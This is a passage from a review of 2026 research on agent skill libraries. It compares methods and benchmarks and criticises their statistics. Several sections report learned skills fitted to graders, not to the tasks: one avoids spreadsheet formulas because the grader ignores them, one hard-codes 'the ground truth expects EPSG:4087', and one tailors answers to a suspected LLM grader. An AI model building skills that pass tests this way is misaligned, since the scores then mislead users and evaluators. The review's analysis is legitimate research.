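The choice of model may matter more. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same methods with five other models on five benchmarks, four of which had between 134 and 1,400 test tasks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the skills. The average test gain was 13.3 points for SkillOpt, 8.7 for EvoSkill and 5.5 for Trace2Skill. The three methods scored below the no-skill baseline in 6 of 75 cases, compared with 4 of 18 in the study by Piao and colleagues.

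Practice also made a clear difference in this experiment. A one-shot skill, also from GPT-5.6-Sol, raised the score in 9 of 25 cases and lowered it in 11. So the finding that practice adds almost nothing may apply only when a weaker model revises its own skills. But Feng and colleagues don't report training scores, so their results don't show how much of the training gain carried over.

### How a useful fix becomes a bad rule

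Piao and colleagues compare two edits from one SkillOpt run on RBioBench. In round 2, SkillOpt added general checks, such as whether all the required files exist and have the right number of rows and columns. This raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10.

In round 9, SkillOpt replaced an instruction to create summary files "when required" with one to "always" create them. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5, so the edit would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the training score. The new rule suits tasks that require a summary file, but the skill now also applies it to tasks that don't.

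Other skills that transferred poorly have the same fault. One hard-codes particular column names and an output file as if every task had them, and another applies a checklist with no indication of when it is relevant. Each edit was a response to the failures of one round, but it is worded to cover every future task.

This is a plausible account of how skills overfit, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Piao and colleagues didn't count how often such rules occur. The 5-point fall in the paired example amounts to two test tasks. SkillOpt is also an odd choice for the example, because the training score of its final RBioBench skill was too low to be mistaken for a success.

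A held-out test can miss overfitting if the test tasks share a peculiarity with the training tasks. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a learned spreadsheet skill that tells the agent to write computed values and "NEVER formula strings". The agent's spreadsheet software doesn't calculate formulas, so the grader finds an empty cell wherever the agent wrote a formula. The rule therefore helps on every test task with this grader. But an office worker often wants the formula, because a fixed total won't change when someone corrects a figure above it.

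*SkillEvoReg* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The right answer to 92 of the 217 test questions is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. SkillOpt's skill repeatedly steers the agent towards this answer. That raises the score on LiveMath, but it would be bad advice for almost any other mathematics test.

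### What a judge can tell from reading a skill

Running a skill on new tasks is expensive, so it would be useful if a model could spot a bad skill by reading it. After all the runs finished, Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol score each skill from its text alone. The largest share of the score, 30 percent, depended on whether the skill described a reusable procedure or hard-coded the details of particular tasks. The rest depended on whether it specified when its rules applied, gave instructions an agent could act on, covered how to handle failures without harmful blanket rules, and was short enough to follow.

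They then compared every pair of skills on the same benchmark, including those from their own method, GSO. The skill with the higher judge score also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86 percent.

The results vary greatly between benchmarks. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge agreed with the test in 13 of 21 pairs, but six of those 13 compare GSO with another method. GSO was an easy case, with by far the highest judge score and the highest test score. Among the other six skills, the judge did no better than chance, as it agreed with the test on seven pairs and disagreed on seven, and one pair tied.

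On the other five benchmarks combined, the judge was right about 95 of the 96 pairs whose test scores differed. The one miss was unavoidable because two RBioBench skills ranked in opposite orders on Clinical and Omics.

This agreement is suspiciously high, because many of these pairs differ by a single test task, or by less than a point on HealthBench. Differences this small are mostly luck, which no judge can detect from the text of a skill. Piao and colleagues describe the result as agreement after the fact, not a prediction. A better test would set the judge's questions and weights in advance, then apply them to new skills.

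*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports a much worse result. GPT-5.4 was given two skills, with no criteria for judging them, and had to pick the one that would perform better. It was right in 46.4 percent of 151 pairs, and in only 15.8 percent of those where the skills' effects differed by at least 5 points. Giving the model explicit questions may help, since judging by a general impression of quality seems to favour skills that merely read well.

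Single edits were much harder to judge. For 45 edits from the training runs, GPT-5.6-Sol estimated the chance that each would fix a task and the chance that it would break one. The rank correlation between its overall estimate and the change in test score was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench, which is not statistically significant with 21 edits, and about zero on RBioBench. GPT-5.6-Sol predicted that both SkillOpt edits described above would do harm, and was wrong about the first. Noise accounts for part of the mismatch, because the measured effect of one edit on 40 test tasks is very noisy.

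### GSO: a new skill for every task

As a remedy, Piao and colleagues propose to stop reusing skills. Their method, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps only a guide on how to write skills. Its six parts cover how to read a task, choose tools and sources, write a procedure, check the result, find what went wrong, and repair it.

For each new task, the model reads the guide and the task's instructions, input files and available tools, then writes a skill for that task alone. The agent follows the skill, checks its own output and may try once more. It then discards the skill, so a column name from one spreadsheet can't be applied as a rule to the next.

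Only the guide learns from practice. When a training task fails, the model finds the first step that went wrong and rewrites the part of the guide responsible for it. The old and new guides then run on the same validation tasks, and the edit receives a score:

edit score = tasks fixed − 2 × tasks broken

GSO keeps the edit only if this score is above zero. An edit that fixes three tasks and breaks one scores +1, so GSO keeps it. One that fixes two and breaks one scores 0, so GSO rejects it.

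| Benchmark | Test score, no skill | Best of the six other methods | GSO | GSO's training gain | GSO's test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 27.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | +12.5 | +32.5 |
| RBioBench Clinical | 58.8 | 64.7 | 76.5 | +5.0 | +17.6 |
| RBioBench Omics | 43.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 | +5.0 | +17.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 17.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | +12.5 | +30.0 |
| HealthBench | 23.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 | +18.0 | +12.8 |
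| SciVisAgentBench | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.0 | −5.0 | +11.7 |

GSO has the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Its leads on SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench are large enough to stand out even with 40 tasks.

But Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. On every test task, only GSO gets an extra model call to study the task and write the skill, and only its agent can check its work and try again. GSO also starts from a human-written guide that tells the model to identify the required outputs and verify them.

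Without two more runs, we can't tell whether the learning contributed most of the gain or none of it. One run would give the agent without a skill the same extra call and retry, and the other would use GSO's original guide, before any learning.

On five of the six benchmarks, GSO's test gain is 12 to 20 points larger than its training gain. If the guide simply generalised well, the two gains should be about equal. A possible explanation is that the agent could retry in the test but not when the researchers measured the training scores.

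GSO doesn't keep a skill library, so even if the learning turns out to matter, its success wouldn't show that such libraries carry over to different kinds of tasks. Its success fits the pattern in the coding experiments, where the ability to write skills carried over better than the skills themselves. Piao and colleagues trained a separate guide for each benchmark and left open whether a guide learned on one kind of task would help on another.

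### SkillBoost: several repairs for each failure

Other researchers have kept the reusable skill and tried to control how it changes. In SkillBoost, a model traces a group of failures to one part of the skill and writes four alternative repairs, some narrow and some broader. SkillBoost tries all four on the failed tasks and the best two on the full training set. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes more tasks than it breaks and the number broken stays below a limit. In one case, expanding a spreadsheet rule from 87 to 150 lines fixed 20 tasks but broke 23, so SkillBoost rejected the change.

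Lin and colleagues tested SkillBoost with five models on four benchmarks. SkillBoost had a higher held-out score than SkillOpt in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 9.0 points on average. Its advantage was clearest on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly. With one Qwen model, the BFCL score was 50.7 percent without a skill, 31.3 percent with SkillOpt's skill, 24.0 percent with Trace2Skill's and 53.0 percent with SkillBoost's.

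They also report the test score minus the training score, which averages −0.1 points for SkillBoost, −7.8 for SkillOpt and −9.5 for Trace2Skill. These gaps aren't corrected for the difficulty of the test tasks, but all three methods were run on the same tasks, so the differences between the averages suggest that SkillBoost overfits less.

SkillBoost's individual gaps are suspiciously small. On LiveMath, they lie between −1.1 and +1.7 points for all five models. The training set has only 35 questions, so chance alone should typically produce gaps of about 9 points, even for a skill that generalises perfectly. Something other than good generalisation must have kept the two scores so close, perhaps the choice of which version of each skill to report.

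Lin and colleagues also tested a frozen LiveMath skill on another mathematics benchmark, OlympiadBench. Two models scored 50 and 60 percent with it, compared with 44 and 46 percent with a human-written skill. This is encouraging, but they report no scores for the models without a skill, and the round percentages suggest a test of perhaps 50 questions.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested the methods under a larger change, using simulated trading tasks. After five practice episodes, the agent faced either new episodes of the same kind or new episodes that also had different opponents or presented the market data differently.

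| Method | Gain on similar episodes | Gain on changed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

Gains are measured in the benchmark's own units. SkillBoost and Trace2Skill each kept about a third of their gain, while the other three methods scored below the agent that learned nothing. SkillBoost's developers ran this test, so it isn't independent confirmation.

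### SkillEvoReg: keeping a skill from growing too specific

Nie and colleagues first followed one SkillOpt run on SpreadsheetBench for eight epochs (passes through the training tasks). They tested it on 40 tasks with familiar workbook layouts and 40 with changed ones. The changed workbooks had more sheets, more merged cells and more formulas that refer to other sheets, but the tasks required the same kinds of operations. The table gives success rates in percent.

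| Skill | Training | Familiar layouts | Changed layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40.0 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| After epoch 4 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 46.7 |
| After epoch 8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

Between epochs 4 and 8, the score rose on familiar layouts and fell on changed ones, while the skill kept getting longer, ending at nearly 24 times its original length. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, which is reasonable, but part of the fall may be due to chance. Epoch 4 had the best score of the eight on changed layouts, so some decline afterwards was likely. Thirteen tasks got worse and five got better, which is not quite a significant difference even before accounting for the choice of the best epoch as the starting point.

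The skill also carried over better than the falling score suggests. More practice after epoch 4 may have done harm, but the final skill still scored higher than the starting one, by 21.7 points in training, 10.8 on familiar layouts and 25.0 on changed ones.

SkillEvoReg adds three safeguards to an existing learning method:

- While the model writes an update, SkillEvoReg hides random parts of the skill, so that the update doesn't depend too closely on their wording.
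- If an update makes the skill much more complex, an editor may merge, rewrite or delete the new material, but can change only closely related parts of the old skill.
- SkillEvoReg alters a solved training task in a way that targets the new edit. If the old skill still works on the altered task but the new one doesn't, the model gets one chance to repair the edit.

On 200 held-out SpreadsheetBench tasks, the final skill scored 59.3 percent with these safeguards and 47.0 percent without them. That gap overstates the benefit, because SkillOpt's score without the safeguards fell by nearly 8 points in the last epoch. A user would install the version chosen on validation tasks, which scored 58.5 percent with the safeguards and 54.8 percent without them, after epoch 7. That difference of about 4 points could be chance, though the final skill with safeguards was also less than half as long as the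 one without.

SkillEvoReg made almost no difference on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, and lowered the final skill's score on LiveMath to 30.2 percent, compared with 36.4 without the safeguards. Most of the LiveMath skill's decline late in training came from questions with the "stronger result" answer, because SkillEvoReg had cut back the repeated advice to choose it. Removing an overfitted rule can therefore lower a held-out score if the rule also helps on the held-out questions.

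On SkillEvolBench, a second round of learning from the same tasks lowered success on new tasks from 31.7 to 29.4 percent, while the same round with SkillEvoReg raised it to 33.3 percent. SkillEvoReg did better on tasks that combine skills (26.7 percent against 13.3) and worse on tasks in a changed context (31.7 against 40.0). On ContinualSkillBench, where a library grows over a sequence of tasks, SkillEvoReg did better on held-out tasks in four of five fields and slightly worse in the fifth, office work.

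### Libraries used by a different model

Like SkillEvoReg, EvoMoSkill is designed to keep one edit from affecting unrelated tasks. It divides the library into a shared skill and several expert skills, each for one family of tasks. A router gives the agent the shared skill and at most one expert skill. When Feng and colleagues trained a single skill for all tasks instead, the score was lower in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried, by 6.8 points on average.

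They then gave each library to models it wasn't trained for. The table shows success rates in percent on tasks not used in training. The household tasks are from ALFWorld.

| Tasks | Library trained for | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | No library | 40.3 | 32.1 | 80.6 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 86.6 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 95.5 |
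| SearchQA | No library | 72.3 | 68.2 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 77.4 | 86.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 78.1 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | No library | 22.5 | 9.6 | 56.8 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 42.9 | 27.5 | 74.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 36.4 | 28.9 | 69.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3 | 23.6 | 80.7 |

All 18 transfers scored higher than using no skill, by 2.9 to 50.0 points. The average gain was 16.7 points with another model's library and 23.1 with the model's own, so about 70 percent of the benefit carried over. But a library trained for the target model did best in all nine comparisons, which is very unlikely to be chance.

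A stronger model's library wasn't necessarily the better substitute. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did better with Qwen3-32B's library than with Opus's on all three benchmarks, by 17 points on the household tasks. Advice based on Opus's failures may leave out steps that a small model gets wrong but Opus never does.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote every library in this experiment, and the executing models influenced the libraries only through their successes and failures. The results therefore show that instructions written by one strong model work for several others, but not that a small model could write a library that helps Opus. The experiment also changed only the executing model, not the kind of task.

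Feng and colleagues tested new types of task separately by leaving one type of household chore out of training. They did this once with chores that involve two objects and once with chores that involve examining something under a lamp.

| Model | Two objects, included in training | Two objects, left out | Lamp, included in training | Lamp, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12 of 17 | 9 | 18 of 18 | 16 |
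| Qwen3.5-4B | 17 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 18 |

No model lost more than three tasks when its library didn't cover the chore. Feng and colleagues don't give no-skill scores for these two types of chore. But Qwen3.5-4B solved only 32 percent of all household tasks without a library, so skills learned on other chores probably helped it a lot in solving 14 of 17 tasks of one type and 13 of 18 of the other. SkillRL did much worse in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, solving 3 of 24 held-out two-object tasks. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.6-Sol's training data may have covered ALFWorld well enough for it to write advice that suits the missing chores.

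## SkillEvolBench and ContinualSkillBench: is the written skill what helps?

An agent that has practised may do better because it wrote good skills or because it can look back at its earlier work. Comparing it with an agent that has neither can't distinguish between these explanations. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) and *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a third agent, which keeps its earlier work but writes no skills. On average, this agent did at least as well as the agents with skill libraries.

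### A family of six tasks

SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks covering six kinds of work: fixing code, calling online services, processing data, converting documents, summarising research, and handling email and schedules. Each kind has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family require the same basic procedure. The agent learns from three tasks in each family and is tested on the other three. The table shows the family about missing values in data.

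| Task | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average order amount | Learning | Some values are missing |
| Regional sales totals | Learning | Grouping the rows by region can silently drop those with no region |
| Employee statistics | Learning | Placeholder numbers stand in for missing values |
| Channel conversion rates | Test: changed context | The need to handle missing values is only implied |
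| Temperature analysis | Test: tempting shortcut | Replacing missing readings with zero is easy but wrong |
| Unified product inventory | Test: combination | The agent also has to match up records from several sources, a skill from another family |

The agent first works through all 15 learning tasks for one kind of work. A separate call to the same model receives a condensed record of each attempt and the grader's feedback, and can write a skill, revise one or leave the library unchanged. Lei and colleagues give it detailed instructions, including to prepare future agents for traps and never to record the answer to a particular task. They then freeze the library for the 15 tests. Finally, in a step they call replay, the agent repeats the learning tasks with the frozen library. The next kind of work starts with a new library.

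They compare several sources of help:

- No skills and no memory of earlier tasks.
- Raw records of the agent's attempts at the learning tasks in the same family.
- Skills the model writes for itself, revised either only after failures or after every learning task. In another version, the model writes the skill from a description of the family before attempting anything, and never revises it.
- Prepared starting skills, which a model drafted and the researchers edited. These cover the first learning task in a family and deliberately leave gaps that the later tasks expose.

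A program shortens the raw records. It keeps the first four and last eight events of each attempt, plus any event in between that involves an error or the grader's output. It also removes the model's recorded reasoning and limits each record to about 8,000 tokens.

### Better on replay, worse on new tasks

The table gives success rates in percent for ten models. The skills are those each model wrote for itself and revised after failures.

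| Model | Learning tasks, no skills | Learning tasks, while writing skills | Replay | Frozen tests, no skills | Frozen tests, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 48.9 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 46.7 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 41.1 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
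| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.4 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 43.3 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Average | 40.1 | 41.7 | 44.1 | 34.7 | 32.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10 points on replay and lost 5.6 on the frozen tests. If we treat replay as the training score, the average training gain is 4.0 points and the average test gain is −2.6 points. Retention (test gain minus training gain) is therefore −6.6 points.

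No single model's result is reliable, because each model took the 90 frozen tests only once. Opus's loss, for example, amounts to five tests, with a standard error of about 5 points. The pattern across models is more convincing. Eight models did worse with the skills and one did better, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4 percent of the time.

Scores on a single kind of test are even less precise, because each kind has only 30 tests, worth 3.3 points each. When GPT-5.4 used starting skills revised after every learning task, its score on changed contexts fell by 3.3 points. Lei and colleagues suggest that it failed to recognise when a skill was needed, but the fall amounts to only one test.

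The replay gains also call for some caution, because Lei and colleagues compare each replay with the first and only attempt by the agent without skills. This is fair in principle, since an agent with no memory should do equally well on average the second time, but a second run would have shown how much its score varies by chance.

More importantly, the library already contains lessons from the grader's feedback on these exact tasks. A higher replay score shows that the agent can fix a mistake after feedback, which is useful but doesn't show that its skills transfer to different tasks. Scores from the learning phase are even weaker evidence, because the agent attempts the first task in each family before it has a skill for that family.

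### Raw records and shortcuts

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tests, so we can add up the results for all ten models. The table shows how many frozen tests the agents solved.

| Help given to the agent | Changed context (of 300) | Shortcut (of 300) | Combination (of 300) | All (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 131 | 66 | 312 |
| Raw records | 127 | 134 | 77 | 338 |
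| Own skills, revised after failures | 111 | 115 | 63 | 289 |
| Own skills, revised after every learning task | 122 | 123 | 71 | 316 |
| Starting skills, never revised | 114 | 119 | 57 | 290 |
| Starting skills, revised after every learning task | 123 | 122 | 74 | 319 |

With each of the four kinds of library, the agents solved fewer shortcut tests than they did without skills. When they used their own skills, revised after failures, 16 of the 23 lost successes were on shortcut tests. The missing-values family suggests how a correct skill might do harm. Its skill covers ways to remove or fill in missing values, so an agent that follows it may be quicker to replace a missing temperature with zero. Lei and colleagues don't report whether any agent did this.

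Agents also solved 289 tests with skills written before any attempt, so the model gained nothing from experience when it revised its skills only after failures. Agents did better when the model revised its skills after every learning task, but only about as well as they did with no skills.

Raw records gave the best average, 37.6 percent, compared with 34.7 without help and 35.4 with the best library in the table. These margins are modest. If all 900 pairs of attempts were independent, a difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, assuming typical agreement within pairs. The actual error is probably larger because the ten models took the same 90 tests.

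Lei and colleagues conclude that turning a record into a skill discards details the agent needs later. That is plausible, but the agents also received records and skills differently. The benchmark uses its own labels to give the agent three records from the right family every time. An agent with a library has skills for all five families and must recognise which to open. Putting the right family's skill directly in the prompt would be a fairer comparison. Testing raw records without the labels would also help, since an agent at work doesn't have them.

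However, the model that wrote the skills was given longer records than the raw-record agent was, including the recorded reasoning. The combination tests also require skills from other families, which only the library could supply, yet the raw-record agent still did slightly better on them.

Ten of the 30 combination tests could hardly show a difference between kinds of help because scores on them were so low. No model solved any of the email and scheduling tests with any kind of help, and the average in data processing was 4.5 percent. Scores depended much more on the kind of work than on the kind of help. On the frozen tests, average scores differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest kinds of work, and by 5.4 points between the best and worst kinds of help.

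### Larger libraries

To try to keep skills from losing useful detail, Lei and colleagues required every revision to add or update a script, a reference document or a template. The libraries grew, but the number of frozen tests solved fell from 316 to 302 with the models' own skills and from 319 to 312 with starting skills.

Some models scored higher with their own skills and others scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 36.7 to 27.8 percent. Lei and colleagues suggest that extra files help when they contain a check or procedure the agent will need again, and otherwise give the agent more to search through. Small differences, such as the two extra tests Opus passed, can't confirm this.

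Skills also made the agents more expensive to run. Starting skills that nobody revised added an average of 7.7 cents per task and lowered the success rate. Starting skills with compulsory extra files added 11.9 cents and did not change the success rate.

### ContinualSkillBench: learning over 100 tasks

SkillEvolBench gives an agent only three tasks to learn each procedure from. ContinualSkillBench has five fields with 100 tasks each, arranged roughly from easy to hard. In finance, the first task is to find a company's cash holdings for two years in a table. Task 35 is to calculate a percentage growth rate, task 50 is to judge whether a company can pay its short-term bills, and task 81 is to write a program that calculates a company's cost of capital. All four require finding the right figures for the right period.

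After each task, the agent reads the grader's feedback and may create or revise skills. Because the library is never frozen, the benchmark measures how well an agent learns while it works, as the online version of AWM did on websites. The table compares agents that start fresh on every task with agents that keep their earlier work and their skills. Scores are percentages of the available credit.

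| Field | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 28.6 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 62.9 | 55.6 → 59.5 |
| Finance | 13.5 → 18.5 | 43.5 → 49.5 | 41.4 → 44.2 |
| Healthcare | 29.7 → 42.4 | 37.9 → 61.4 | 42.2 → 63.1 |
| Office work | 23.1 → 30.8 | 71.8 → 72.3 | 70.7 → 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 → 20.0 | 67.0 → 74.5 | 66.0 → 65.2 |

Working through the tasks in sequence raised 13 of the 15 scores, and the average gain across all 15 was 7.1 points. Healthcare accounts for more than half of the total gain, with an average of 19 points compared with about 4 in the other fields.

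On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32.1 to 85.7 percent correct. It probably learned what form of answer the grader accepts, since it seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen tasks.

One of the skills Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, for open-ended medical questions, also supports this. Its instructions are to write the output file before doing anything else and to answer with a structured object, not a single letter. It also includes a note that the grader may be a language model with a list of criteria, so the answer should cover several aspects of the question. This advice is sensible for the benchmark, but most of it would be of little use to a doctor.

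### Earlier work in context, with and without a library

To find out what the library contributes, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields without letting them write skills. These agents still kept their earlier work and the grader's feedback. The scores below include only tasks where all three agents produced a valid answer, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Field | Each task alone | Earlier work in context | Earlier work and a skill library |
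|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Law | 58.5 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| | Finance | 43.2 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| | Healthcare | 38.0 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Law | 55.6 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| | Finance | 43.8 | 40.3 | 46.0 |
| | Healthcare | 42.2 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | | 46.9 | 58.5 | 58.2 |

On average, having earlier work in context produced the whole gain, and the library added nothing. The difference between the last two averages has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so either agent could still have a real advantage of 3 or 4 points.

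Guan and colleagues gave the agent its earlier work along with the library, and didn't test an agent with the library alone. Their experiment therefore shows what skills add to memory, but not whether they can replace it. That matters for anyone who wants to use a library in a new session, or after the history has grown too long to keep.

In healthcare, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.4 percent when it retrieved only fragments of its earlier work. It scored 65.8 percent with its earlier work in context, 63.1 percent with the library as well, and 42.2 percent with neither. So an agent that has to search its history may lose part of the benefit of its earlier work, and a library could be more useful in that situation.

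Explicit skills did help a little on questions with one exact answer, where the agent with a library did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. Judging by the percentages, it answered 136 of 158 correctly, compared with 129 for the agent without a library. The agent without a library did better in five of six comparisons on open-ended answers, which were graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that a skill keeps the agent to a strict format or procedure, which helps when the answer has to be exact but can make open-ended answers too much like earlier ones. The pattern is consistent across the two models, though the advantage on exact-answer questions is small, at seven questions.

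GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote the most skills, ending with 384 across the five fields compared with 205 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it used its skills less often. In mathematics it wrote 97 skills for 100 tasks, which suggests that it was saving solutions to individual tasks.

Even a perfect library could have supplied only some of the skills a task needed. Although the benchmark places related tasks close together, the researchers estimate that only 35.5 percent of the main skills a task required had come up in earlier tasks.

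### Feedback from outside and from the agent itself

In both benchmarks, a grader tells the agent how it did. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares outside feedback with an agent's own review of its work. It has 20 tasks, each with several versions that differ in details such as the input data, for 100 versions in all. A model writes skills from one version of a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them on every version. This is close to an in-distribution test because all versions of a task follow the same procedure.

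With self-feedback, the model tries its skills, reviews the attempt and revises the skills. With teacher feedback, it can question a second model, the teacher, after a failed attempt. The teacher can read a human-written skill for the task and gives hints without revealing the skill. Two other methods use neither kind of feedback. One writes the skills in a single pass, and the other, Skill Creator, follows a structured procedure from Anthropic. The table shows success rates averaged over six skill-writing models.

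| Skills | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| Single pass | 30.4 |
| Self-feedback | 31.1 |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5 |
| Skill Creator | 27.3 |
| Human-written | 74.5 |

All four methods helped a lot but fell far short of the human-written skills. The gap is partly due to how the tasks were selected, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks where an agent without skills failed at least half the time and a human-written skill had led to at least one success on each version.

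The paper concludes that outside feedback produces real improvement over repeated revisions, while self-feedback leads to drift. The averages don't support this, since self-feedback scored 3.6 points higher than teacher feedback. That difference has a standard error of about 5 points across the 20 tasks, so it doesn't show that self-feedback is better either.

The evidence for this conclusion comes from a separate experiment with more rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills for three tasks, on scheduling, job-offer letters and court forms, and revised them up to three times. With feedback from a teacher, accuracy rose steadily through all three revisions. With self-feedback, it rose after the first revision and then fell sharply.

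A model plausibly runs out of things to learn from judging its own work, but the experiment covers only one skill-writing model and 17 versions of three tasks. In the main experiment, which allowed fewer revisions, self-feedback averaged 53.5 percent on the same three tasks across six models, and teacher feedback averaged 30.9 percent.

Outside feedback can also make a skill too specific. One task is to find the earthquake farthest from the edge of a tectonic plate. After teacher feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that hard-codes the plate's name, the column names and the map projection, with the comment "The ground truth expects EPSG:4087" (a code for that projection). The skill fails on versions of the task that need a different plate or projection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's skill for the same task looks for the right column under several possible names. Opus's skill contains information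 about how to pass a particular test, as does the robot library whose learner had read the checker's code.

### Why SkillRL's results point the other way

Xia and colleagues, who built SkillRL, argue that raw records are long and full of irrelevant steps, and that experience has to be distilled before it transfers. When they replaced SkillRL's library with raw records, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 61.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 72.7 to 50.2 percent on WebShop. Plain GRPO, which uses neither skills nor records, scored 77.6 and 66.1 percent, so the raw records seem to have lowered performance.

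The choice of household and shopping tasks doesn't explain the disagreement. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also used ALFWorld and WebShop, and found that putting unedited records in the prompt was competitive with three methods that condense them into lessons, including AWM. The paper recommends testing any new method of this kind against the records it condenses.

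A more likely explanation is that the papers differ in which model writes the skills and which model uses them. In SkillEvolBench, each model writes skills for itself from its own attempts. In SkillRL, the much stronger o3 writes them for a 7-billion-parameter model, while the raw records come from the small model, which solves only 14.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks before training. SkillRL therefore compares o3's advice with records of mostly failed attempts, and o3 may know things about household tasks that no record contains. Giving the small model records of o3's successful attempts would separate the benefit of distilling records into skills from the benefit of a better teacher.

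The small model may also be worse at picking out what matters in a long record. The large models in SkillEvolBench could apparently use three records of up to 8,000 tokens each.

The gap could also come from training. Without the initial fine-tuning on worked examples, SkillRL scored 65.2 percent on ALFWorld and 46.5 percent on WebShop, about the same as the version with raw records. If the raw-record version had no comparable practice in using records, that difference alone could account for most of the gap.

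How much of a task a skill covers may also matter. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), agents given skills taken from single subtasks did better on average than agents without memory, while agents given skills taken from whole tasks tended to do worse. Skills written as text also transferred better than skills written as code. SkillEvolBench's skills come from records of whole tasks, so its results may partly reflect that choice rather than a general weakness of written skills.

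Distilling many attempts at once may also help. SkillEvolBench's libraries develop by editing a skill after one attempt at a time, and *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports that merging lessons from a broad set of attempts in parallel works better. Skills from one model's attempts raised a larger model's score on questions about Wikipedia tables by as much as 57.65 points. These skills also did better than a memory like ReasoningBank's, but ReasoningBank stores lessons, so this comparison doesn't show that skills beat raw records.

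More examples don't always produce a better skill, though. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write skills in a single pass for the three office tasks, the success rate was 56.7 percent with one example per task, 23.3 percent with three, and 27.8 percent with five. They think the model left out specific details to make the skill fit every example. The samples are small, but the result agrees with Lei and colleagues' view that general skills can lose the details that made them useful.

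## Large collections: when the agent must find the skill itself

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the right skill in the prompt or gave the agent a small library built for the kind of task at hand. An agent with a large public collection has to search thousands of entries, recognise a relevant skill from its name and short description, and adapt it to a task its author never saw. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4 percent of tasks without skills, 51.2 percent with skills written for those tasks, and 38.4 percent when it had to search 34,000 public skills that didn't include the tailored ones.

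### What a supplied skill measures

Each task in the SkillsBench benchmark comes with one to seven skills that the task's author considers helpful. The benchmark compares the same agent with and without these skills. In the results that Jiang and colleagues cite, the supplied skills helped a good deal, but skills that models wrote for themselves before trying the task did not. This is not surprising, because a skill written that way contains only what the model already knew.

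The supplied skills can be very close to the task. In one task, the agent must find the days when American rivers flooded at certain monitoring stations. One skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, note that these three skills together almost spell out the solution.

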